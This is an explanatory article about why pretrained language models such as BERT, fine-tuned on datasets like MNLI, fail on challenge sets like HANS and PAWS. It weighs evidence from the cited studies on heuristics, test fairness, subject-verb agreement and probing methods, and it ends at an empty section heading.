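# Why pretrained language models can fail to generalise despite large pretraining corpora

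## Why would anyone expect pretraining to prevent these failures?

Researchers train most modern language models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large body of unlabelled text and learns to predict hidden words or the words that come next. In fine-tuning, the same network trains further on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is trained this way, and most of the early research on how such models generalise concerns BERT or its close relatives.

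After fine-tuning, pretrained language models score well on test examples that resemble their fine-tuning data, but they can fail badly on examples built so that surface cues point to the wrong answer. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives the example of BERT, which, when fine-tuned on a standard dataset, is likely to answer that *the detective followed the suspect* entails *the suspect followed the detective*. This is odd only if pretraining should have helped. One reason to think so is that BERT's training text ran to billions of words of English, in which word order regularly shows who did what to whom. The competing explanations of the failure reject different parts of the reasoning behind this expectation.

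### Pretraining and fine-tuning in BERT

The main pretraining task in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is masked language modelling. A random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage are selected, and the network has to predict them from the text on both sides. In the paper's example, *my dog is hairy*, if *hairy* is selected, the network receives a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word 10% of the time, as in *my dog is apple*, and the unchanged sentence the remaining 10% of the time. In each case the network assigns a probability to each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of *hairy*.

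The random and unchanged words force the network to maintain a representation of every token in its context, including those that are not masked, because it cannot distinguish the genuine visible words from the replaced ones.

BERT's second pretraining task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues added it to help with tasks about pairs of sentences. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, later dropped it and found that results on such tasks stayed level or rose slightly. Their model, RoBERTa, is essentially BERT trained for longer on more text.

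BERT was pretrained on a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), about 16 GB of text in all, and training passed over this text roughly 40 times. RoBERTa was pretrained on just over 160 GB, made up of BERT's text, 76 GB of news articles, 38 GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 31 GB of story-like web text. Linzen estimates that RoBERTa's corpus contains around 28 billion words, and that a person can expect to hear and read fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

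Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input and uses the network's final vector at that position, *C*, as a summary of the whole input. In the smaller version of BERT, *C* has 768 numbers. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, a matrix *W* with a row for each possible label, and the model's label probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax turns arbitrary scores into probabilities that sum to one. A task with three labels therefore adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights to the 110 million from pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains all the weights, old and new, together on the labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data, at learning rates no higher than half the pretraining peak. They report that anyone starting from the same pretrained model could replicate any of their results in an hour or so on one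 of Google's cloud processors, whereas pretraining took four days on several.

### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The usual fine-tuning dataset is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, describe. These pairs come from it:

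| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

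The label of each test pair is the majority vote of its annotators, who don't always agree. For example, one annotator thought the premise implied that the vegetarian liked cheese.

Williams and colleagues took premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs. The premises average about 22 words, so they total under nine million words, many of them repeated because each premise was paired with several hypotheses. BERT's pretraining text is several hundred times as long as these premises combined.

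Pretraining text clearly contributes something that the labelled pairs do not. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT's architecture on MNLI from random starting weights and reached 67.9% accuracy on held-out pairs. The same architecture with pretrained weights reached 84.5%, and the larger RoBERTa reached 89.1%. Always giving the most common label yields about 36%. Since pretraining adds about 17 points on ordinary examples, it is natural to hope that it also helps with unusual ones.

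### The exposure argument

The hope can be set out as an argument in four steps. Call it the exposure argument.

1. Broad text contains the relevant grammatical structures in quantity: passives, relative clauses, conditionals, and sentences that differ only in which noun is the subject.
2. Predicting words rewards a network for representing those structures.
3. Fine-tuning starts from those representations and keeps them.
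4. The fine-tuned model will therefore use them on new inputs, including inputs unlike its fine-tuning examples.

Each of these steps is reasonable. The first is hard to dispute for common constructions, and the comparison with people makes it look stronger. If a person can learn how English passives work from under 100 million words, 3.3 billion should contain enough of them. The second step is supported by sentences such as *the keys to the old cabinet ___ on the table*. The nearest noun suggests *is*, but a network that tracks which noun is the subject will favour *are*, and training will reward it for that. The third step is supported by how little fine-tuning involves, which is a few thousand new weights, a handful of passes and small updates.

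The fourth step infers what a model's answers depend on from what the model represents, but a model can represent information without using it to answer. A classifier that predicts a label from the vector *C* needs only the features that distinguish the labels in its fine-tuning data. If something cruder than grammar distinguishes them, the first three steps don't imply that the model will use grammar.

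Tu and colleagues call it "one common impression" that diverse pretraining data lets models generalise better to inputs unlike their fine-tuning data. They argue against the strong form of this idea, saying that pretraining does not let a model extrapolate to patterns that its fine-tuning data lacks. A similar idea still appears in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which raises the possibility that fine-tuning matters less for this kind of generalisation because a model with good pretraining at scale "may have already encountered sufficient distributional variation". The textbook presents this as an open problem and leaves a direct answer outside its scope.

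There is some experimental evidence that variety in pretraining matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a controlled study of how models learn facts from varied contexts, reports that low diversity in the pretraining data impairs generalisation to new combinations of fact and sentence template. That task is quite different from NLI, though, and pretraining can help for reasons other than exposure to the structures in the test. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) tests models on two benchmarks that involve translating English sentences into formal representations. Pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, still improved generalisation significantly over training from scratch, while pretraining on protein sequences mostly made it worse. Pretraining on language-like data therefore helps even when the model cannot have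 seen the English constructions being tested, so a better score after pretraining is weak evidence that exposure to those constructions caused the improvement.

Five explanations of the failures compete, and each denies one of the steps:

- The pretrained model never learned the necessary information, so word prediction did not reward it enough and step 2 is false (for very rare structures, step 1 may be false as well).
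- The model has the information but fine-tuning does not teach it that the task calls for it, which denies step 4.
- The fine-tuning data are uninformative, because a crude rule and the correct rule give the same label on nearly every example, and so step 4 has nothing to drive it.
- The network has a preference for features that are easy to extract, so that step 4 fails even where the data contain some evidence for the correct rule.
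- Fine-tuning overwrites or bypasses what pretraining built, which denies step 3.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) named the first of these the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the second the Missed Connection Hypothesis, and they allow that each may be true of different constructions. The items about data and about preference are best read as explanations of why a model misses the connection. They are also compatible, since Linzen points out that what a model learns from a dataset always depends on both the statistics of the data and the learner's inductive bias, meaning its preference among rules that fit the data equally well.

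### Out of which distribution?

Discussions of these failures rely heavily on the term "out-of-distribution". Traditionally, researchers collect one dataset and split it at random, which makes the test in-distribution because its examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different distribution. This distinction is clear for a model with one training stage, but BERT has two, pretraining and fine-tuning, and test examples can resemble the data from one stage but not the other.

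Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, treat the pretraining, fine-tuning and test data as three distributions over inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and factor each as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*). Here *p*(*x*) describes which inputs occur, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes the task, that is, which output is right for a given input. A covariate shift changes only *p*(*x*). They also classify shifts by where they occur, which they call the locus. A shift may lie between the training and test data of a model with one training stage, between fine-tuning and test data, between pretraining and fine-tuning data, or between pretraining and test data when the model is tested without fine-tuning. A study can involve several of these at once, and they classify the work of Tu and colleagues this way.

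*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set generated from templates to expose word-matching and structure-matching heuristics. The rules of entailment are the same in HANS as in MNLI, the fine-tuning dataset, but HANS has many hypotheses that reuse the premise's words without following from it, while MNLI has few. This difference in inputs is an example of covariate shift, and it makes HANS out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data.

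HANS contains ordinary English sentences, such as *The doctor was paid by the actor*, of a type that books and Wikipedia must contain in bulk. As a collection, though, its short template sentences about doctors, actors and judges look nothing like Wikipedia. Hupkes and colleagues remark that tests rarely match the pretraining distribution. But the exposure argument only requires each structure to occur often enough for the network to learn it, whatever the overall mix. One can check this for BERT, since the sources of its text are known. For many later models the training text is not public, and Hupkes and colleagues found that a growing share of studies assume a shift between training and test data without checking.

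Models can handle some departures from the fine-tuning data well. MNLI includes a mild out-of-distribution test, because five of its ten genres appear only in the development and test sets. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the familiar genres and 85.9% on the new ones. Pretraining may not explain why this drop was so small, because ESIM, an older network without such pretraining, lost even less in the tests by Williams and colleagues, falling from 72.3% to 72.1%. A change of genre leaves the usual cues to the label mostly intact, whereas HANS includes examples in which one of those cues points to the wrong label.

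The factorisation also shows what a model can learn from exposure to text. In pretraining, *x* is a passage with gaps and *y* is the missing words. Entailment labels enter only at fine-tuning. Billions of words can familiarise a model with the sentences in HANS, which affects *p*(*x*), but it has to learn how sentence pairs relate to labels from MNLI's 393,000 examples. Even if the pretraining data contained every construction in HANS many thousands of times, the model could still have been trained on very few labelled pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

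## How do fine-tuned models fail, and are the tests fair?

A fine-tuned model may score badly on a challenge set because it followed a bad rule, or because the test has strange sentences or disputable labels. Whether we can tell these causes apart depends on how researchers built the test. HANS deserves the closest look because much of the argument about BERT relies on it.

### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI adopt three heuristics, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

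| Heuristic | Rule | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

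The rules are nested, since a clause inside the premise (a constituent) is also an unbroken run of its words (a subsequence), and any such run uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap). To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded subsequence examples from the lexical overlap set and constituent examples from the subsequence set.

Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which yields pairs such as *The lawyer by the actor ran* and *The actor ran*. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs. A model that follows the heuristics will therefore get 15,000 pairs right and 15,000 wrong.

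If HANS contained *The student read the book*, a model could reject *The book read the student* simply because books don't read. To avoid this, McCoy and colleagues took most of their words from a list in which the nouns, such as *doctor*, *judge* and *senator*, are plausible subjects or objects of all the verbs.

They also checked that models had been trained on the relevant uses of each verb. To recognise that *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer* does not entail *The doctor believed the lawyer*, a model must have learned that a whole clause can follow *believed*. They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every construction the templates require. These constructions presumably appear in the pretraining data too.

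HANS merges MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into non-entailment because they are hard to separate in pairs like *The actor was helped by the judge* and *The actor helped the judge*. This pair is strictly neutral, because the two could have helped each other. But the premise suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, and MNLI's annotators used a loose notion of contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring label of the three and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Merging the two labels before fine-tuning gave similar results.

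### What BERT gets wrong

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, and it reached 84% accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic happened to be right:

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

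An accuracy of 4% means that something about the pairs reliably pushes the model towards the wrong label, as the heuristics predict. Random guessing between entailment and non-entailment would score about 50% in both columns. Random guessing among MNLI's three labels would get about two-thirds of the right-hand column correct, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. The six figures average about 55%, so the model would look like it was guessing if only the total were reported.

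The scores don't show which of the three heuristics BERT follows, since lexical overlap alone would produce the whole pattern. HANS also can't rule out that BERT answers "entailment" to any short, odd sentence pair, which would produce the same scores. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, so there are no low-overlap pairs for comparison.

Accuracy varied a lot between templates. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in Linzen's example of the detective and the suspect. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where *The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists* does not entail *The presidents saw the tourists*, and 49% on clauses under *if* or *unless*.

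The last two figures look similar, but they mean different things. BERT answered "entailment" to 77% of the valid conjunction pairs, such as *The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors* and *The secretaries saw the actors*, and to 61% of the invalid ones, so it barely distinguished them. For clauses introduced by a word such as *because*, where the entailment holds, it answered "entailment" every time, compared with 51% of the time for *if* and *unless*, so it had evidently learned something about these particular words.

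Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, repeated the experiment with both sizes of BERT. The table gives accuracy on some of the templates where the right answer is non-entailment:

| Premise and hypothesis | Smaller BERT, McCoy and colleagues | Smaller BERT, Chien and Kalita | Larger BERT, Chien and Kalita |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 73% | 99% |
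| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 72% | 97% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. / The scientist shouted. | 6% | 29% | 67% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 49% | 77% | 99% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. / The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0% | 0% |
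| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Both teams fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, but it scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects in one experiment and 73% in the other. The gap probably comes from details of the fine-tuning, including chance differences between runs, so the best-known failure on HANS is not a fixed property of BERT. The failures on passives, on *or* and on the main clause next to *unless* are more consistent, since the smaller BERT scored 4% or less on them in both experiments.

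### The same heuristic in paraphrase detection

A similar failure appears with more natural sentences in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs, a common dataset for this task, has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so training on the dataset does little to teach a model to use word order.

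*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but are often not paraphrases. A program labels each word of a real sentence by its part of speech or type of name, then fills the same pattern of labels with the same words in a different order. It turns *Can a bad person become good?* into *Can a good person become bad?* A language model scores how natural the new sentence is, and the program discards it if it scores much lower than the original. Most swaps change the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to the Wikipedia part of the dataset by translating sentences into German and back.

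People then corrected or rejected the swapped sentences, and five raters judged each pair. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. On the remaining pairs in the Quora part of the dataset, individual raters matched the majority 95.8% of the time.

BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary pairs from that dataset but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would do about as well. Zhang and colleagues also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well BERT's confidence ranked true paraphrases above other pairs. BERT scored 35.1, and a random ranking would score about 31, so a stricter cut-off for answering "paraphrase" would have done very little to separate paraphrases from other pairs.

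A model that ignores word order scored only 30% after training on PAWS examples, while BERT rose to 85% with the same extra data. This shows that the pairs do test word order and that BERT can use it. PAWS also makes it less likely that BERT's results on HANS are just a reaction to strange template sentences, since the PAWS sentences come from real questions and BERT made the same kind of mistake on them.

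### Pretraining helps more with words than with structure

HANS and PAWS test whether a model responds to how words are arranged. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) instead tests whether a model can identify how the meanings of individual words relate. It takes premises from SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions, and makes each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase in the premise. For example, *The man is holding a saxophone* becomes *The man is holding an electric guitar*. This counts as a contradiction because, in SNLI, both sentences are taken to describe the same event. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training set, so none is new to models trained on it.

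Three neural networks from before BERT were trained on SNLI and scored between 52% and 66% on this test, although each scored at least 84% on ordinary SNLI pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94%. The networks used pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in. Words like *Mexico* and *Peru* occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, even though a trip to Mexico is not a trip to Peru. One network correctly classified 46% of contradictions when the two words had moderately similar vectors, but only 20% when the vectors were nearly identical.

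Another network, ESIM, seemed to learn the relations between words one pair at a time. It correctly labelled 40% of the test contradictions whose word pair had never appeared in SNLI's contradictions, and 98.5% of those whose pair had appeared there at least 100 times.

BERT did far better. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports 94.3% for BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, against 68.7% for ESIM trained on the same data. Chien and Kalita found 92.2% for the smaller BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

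These scores look somewhat better than they are, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions and always answering "contradiction" would score 87%. But BERT also recognised entailment. It made about 470 errors at 94.3% accuracy, so it got more than half of the 982 entailment pairs right even if every error fell on them. It also wasn't treating high word overlap as a sign of entailment, because the sentences in each pair differ by only a word or so and that rule would have scored about 12%.

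BERT differs from ESIM in architecture as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that pretraining made the difference. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports a more direct comparison, using a related test of word substitution and negation. After training on examples of the task, BERT and a model with pretrained word vectors both succeeded, but both failed when the researchers removed all pretraining. Pretraining therefore supplies knowledge of how words relate. The result also suggests that ordinary word vectors contain much of the knowledge that Glockner's test requires, even though the networks that started from such vectors did poorly on it.

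Chien and Kalita's experiments show the contrast between word replacement and structure most clearly, because they gave both tests to the same model. The smaller BERT that scored 92.2% on word replacement scored 55%, 9% and 5% on the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. ESIM scored under 5% on all three, so pretraining may have helped with structure too, but mostly with the lexical overlap pairs. Chien and Kalita remark that BERT's pretraining text almost certainly contained all of these constructions, but that exposure to them need not teach a model to use them for inference. Their remark is an objection to the fourth step of the exposure argument.

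The difference probably arises because many contradictions in SNLI and MNLI depend on words with conflicting meanings, while far fewer labels depend on how the words are arranged when both sentences use the same words. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to compare words, and pretraining lets it extend the comparison to pairs it hasn't seen.

### Strange sentences and garden paths

HANS is full of sentences that nobody would write, such as *The judge by the actor stopped the banker*, but their oddness alone probably doesn't explain accuracy as low as 5%. Chien and Kalita also gave BERT a set of stress tests by Naik and colleagues, which alter MNLI pairs in ways that are at least as odd, for example by adding *and true is true* to a sentence or introducing spelling errors. The smaller BERT averaged 74% on these tests, about ten points below its score on ordinary MNLI pairs. Oddness clearly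 does some harm, but this drop is far smaller than the one on HANS.

The objection has more force for garden-path sentences, whose opening words lead readers towards the wrong grammatical analysis. HANS includes *Before the actors presented the doctors arrived*, where *the doctors* looks at first like the object of *presented*. Most writers would put a comma after *presented*, but the template omits it. People also misread such sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite a psycholinguistic experiment in which some participants who read *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic* then said that Jerry had played the violin.

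Three of the 15 non-entailment templates are of this kind, all from the subsequence heuristic. Without them, BERT still averages only about 14% on the remaining 12 templates in McCoy and colleagues' results, and under 4% on the two subsequence templates among them, which contain fairly ordinary sentences such as *The managers near the scientist shouted*.

### Whose idea of entailment?

HANS labels follow strict logic, but MNLI's crowdworkers judged by ordinary standards. A model trained on these judgements might answer a HANS pair as a casual reader would and get it wrong. Richardson and colleagues note that NLI labels contain many errors, partly because researchers have always defined the task loosely. The meaning of contradiction also depends on convention. *The president visited Alabama* and *The president visited Mississippi* contradict each other in SNLI, where both sentences must describe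 the same event, but Glockner and colleagues point out that the pair would have been labelled neutral in older datasets.

Some HANS templates are open to this criticism. A casual reader told that *probably the artists saw the authors* might well accept that the artists saw the authors. The same goes for *The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker*, if the reader trusts the tourists. But nobody thinks that *The senators mentioned the artist* means that the artist mentioned the senators, and no labelling convention makes the passive pairs entailments. Disagreement about what counts as entailment can explain a few of BERT's low scores but not the general pattern.

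More recent work has tried to separate mistakes in NLI labels from real disagreement. For *VariErr NLI*, a 2024 dataset, annotators explained their labels and then judged whether the explanations were valid, so that a label without a valid explanation could count as an error. This approach suits data that people label one pair at a time. HANS needs a different check because its labels come from templates, and one badly designed template would mislabel 1,000 pairs.

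*ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces another paraphrase dataset, describes a considerable portion of PAWS as noisy but calls the labelled portion high-quality. It mentions this only in passing and gives no error rate. The noisy part may be the large additional set that Zhang and colleagues released, in which each label depends only on how the program generated the pair. BERT's score of 33.5% comes from pairs that people had checked.

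### How well people do

McCoy and colleagues also gave a sample of HANS to people. Three linguists who didn't know about the project averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged only 76%, although workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The 76% average covers only the 95 workers who answered all ten easy control questions correctly. McCoy and colleagues excluded the other 105.

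HANS is harder for people than MNLI, and it would be unfair to treat 100% as the normal human score. But the crowdworkers' errors differed from BERT's. They scored 75% on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs, while BERT averaged about 97% and 12%. If the crowdworkers had relied on lexical overlap, they too would have done much better on the entailment pairs than on the others.

One would expect balanced errors from people who are tired or in a hurry. Someone who worked out half of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 75% on both kinds of pair. The retained workers spent about nine seconds on each question and earned $2 for 67 of them. The balance shows that the difficulty of HANS can't explain why BERT's errors fall almost entirely on one side. It doesn't show that people never use the heuristics, because an average over many templates can hide failures on a few,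 and the violin experiment suggests that garden paths cause some of these failures.

Another complaint is that challenge sets don't represent the text that models process in practice. Chien and Kalita reply that people may also be lazy and use heuristics, but can always parse a sentence correctly when they need to. The garden-path results make "always" too strong, but the reply is still reasonable if the test is meant to show which rule a model has learned. It works less well if the test is meant to estimate how often the model will be wrong in practice. Pairs that break a heuristic are rare in MNLI, so a model can score low on them and still have a low error rate on ordinary text.

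### Old models and trick questions

Even a fair test can mislead people if they apply its results to the wrong models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they were failures of current ones. His main example is a 2017 study in which adding misleading text to reading-comprehension passages led the best systems of the time to give wrong answers. On one version of that test, the best system from 2017 scored 39 out of 100, BERT scored 64, and a model from 2019 scored 69. Bowman criticises Linzen, among others, for citing the 2017 study to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

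Bowman makes a similar complaint about research on BERT itself. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Better models were available and would often have worked with the same code. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

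A fair report of the HANS result would say that the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, failed on a test designed to find such failures. It would also say that this model was released in 2018 and is far weaker than the models of 2026. The result still helps explain how a pretrained model can fail, but only evidence from later models can show whether they fail in the same way.

Bowman also argues that absolute scores mean nothing on adversarially collected tests, where people write examples until a particular model gets them wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test that consists only of its mistakes. This objection doesn't apply to HANS, PAWS or Glockner's test. Their designers chose examples that would defeat a particular heuristic or require a particular kind of knowledge, not by checking which ones BERT got wrong. A model that used the right rule could have scored well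 on all three, and BERT did score well on Glockner's.

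## Does predicting words teach a model the structures these tests need?

The first two steps of the exposure argument are that ordinary text contains the structures that tests like HANS depend on, and that predicting hidden words rewards a network for representing them. The size of the reward depends on how much representing a structure improves the network's predictions, which varies a lot from sentence to sentence.

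In *The lawyer saw the ___*, a model must predict the missing last word. The word *the* before the gap indicates a noun, and *lawyer* makes *judge*, *client* and *witness* more likely than *dolphin*. A network can learn both patterns from which words tend to occur near each other. Knowing that the lawyer did the seeing improves the prediction very little, because lawyers presumably see judges about as often as judges see lawyers.

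The word *fled* is a good guess for the gap in *The thief saw the lawyer and ___*, but a worse one in *The lawyer saw the thief and ___*. The words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so a network can make different predictions only if it tracks who saw whom. A model needs the same kind of information to determine that *The doctor was paid by the actor* does not entail *The doctor paid the actor*.

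### How often word order matters

Sentences in which tracking grammatical roles helps a network predict words may be fairly uncommon. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, point out that most clauses resemble *The chef chopped the onion*, where the words reveal who did what regardless of their order. They cite experiments in English and Russian in which people successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject without seeing the word order.

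*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports a similar result for models. Scrambling the input words lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI. But the drop was small or absent when a pretrained language model first guessed the original order from the scrambled words. So the order of words in typical English text adds little information beyond what a good language model can infer from the words themselves.

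A small share of 3.3 billion words is still a lot of text, and BERT does learn something from it. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT's word predictions before any fine-tuning, using 88 sentences from a psycholinguistic experiment. The sentences come in pairs, such as *the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___* and the same sentence with *customer* and *waitress* swapped. The verb *served* fits only the first version.

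For 86% of the items, the larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the sentence it suited. The smaller BERT did so for 75%. Many of the differences were tiny, and the figures fall to 43% and 32% if only differences above 0.01 count. When people filled the same gaps, the share who chose the verb differed between the two versions of the sentence by 0.23 on average. BERT is therefore sensitive to who did what to whom, but much less so than people are.

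### Subject-verb agreement

Learning structure helps a network predict words more directly when a verb must agree with its subject, as in the earlier example of the keys and the cabinet. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. He hid the verb in sentences such as *the game that the guard hates ___ bad* and checked whether BERT scored *is* above *are*.

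Both sizes of BERT chose the correct verb form 96% to 97% of the time on Wikipedia sentences where nouns that differed in number from the subject came between it and the verb, even when there were four such nouns. BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it might have memorised some of these sentences. Goldberg therefore also tested it on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words of real ones with random words of the same grammatical type. The smaller BERT scored 83% on these and the larger 80%, while guessing would score 50%.

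A third set consisted of hand-built sentences. The table compares BERT on some of them with people and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time:

| What stands between subject and verb | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prepositional phrase (*near the scientist*) | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| A relative clause about what the subject did (*that saw the judge*) | 84% | 85% | 56% | 88% |
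| A relative clause about what was done to the subject (*that the judge saw*) | 89% | 85% | 50% | 85% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the LSTM, because BERT trained on more text and could see the words after the gap. Still, BERT did about as well as people. It also does well in languages other than English. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) reports that BERT chose correctly in 94.3% of agreement items across 26 languages, with accuracy above 60% in every language.

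The prepositional-phrase sentences have the same structure as *The managers near the scientist shouted* in HANS. BERT usually picks the verb form that agrees with a noun like *managers*. But after fine-tuning on MNLI, the smaller BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested predicted 94% of the time that such sentences entail the equivalent of *The scientist shouted*. This failure is hard to explain by saying that BERT never learned to find the subject. However, agreement requires less than HANS, because a model could match the verb to the number of the right noun without representing that the managers did the shouting.

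### What probes can show

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to look for grammatical information inside the model. Papadimitriou and colleagues ran sentences with known grammatical structure through BERT and collected the vectors for 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. They trained a small network to tell subjects from objects using only these vectors, leaving BERT unchanged. BERT processes text in a series of layers, each producing a new vector for every word, so they trained a separate probe for each layer.

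For sentences like *The chef chopped the onion*, the probes did well at every layer. This may be only because the vector for *chef* identifies the word and chefs tend to be subjects. So Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the nouns, giving sentences like *The onion chopped the chef*, where this association gives the wrong answer. Probes on the later layers classified the nouns with high accuracy in both versions. When a noun was in an untypical role, probes on the early layers tended to assign it its usual role instead. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, the probes did no better than chance on nouns in untypical roles. BERT's later layers therefore contain information about roles that comes from word order.

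Most probing studies lack such a stringent test, and a high score can then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word occurred. The model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. They defined

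selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a test on ELMo, a pretrained model from the same year as BERT, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of real tags and 92.8% of random tags right. Its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum for each tag, got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes look equally informative on real tags alone, but the larger one could have scored high largely by memorising words.

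*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to the control task. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for a task about natural language. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

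Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained models on tasks that either did or did not require a property such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. A probe can therefore detect information that a model retains but does not need for its task.

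*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a more direct test. It removes a property, such as part of speech, from the model's vectors, passes the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. If they barely change, the model wasn't relying on that property. The test showed that a high probing score for a property does not mean BERT uses it to predict words. Even if a model does use a property to predict words, it may not use it to choose an entailment label.

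### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

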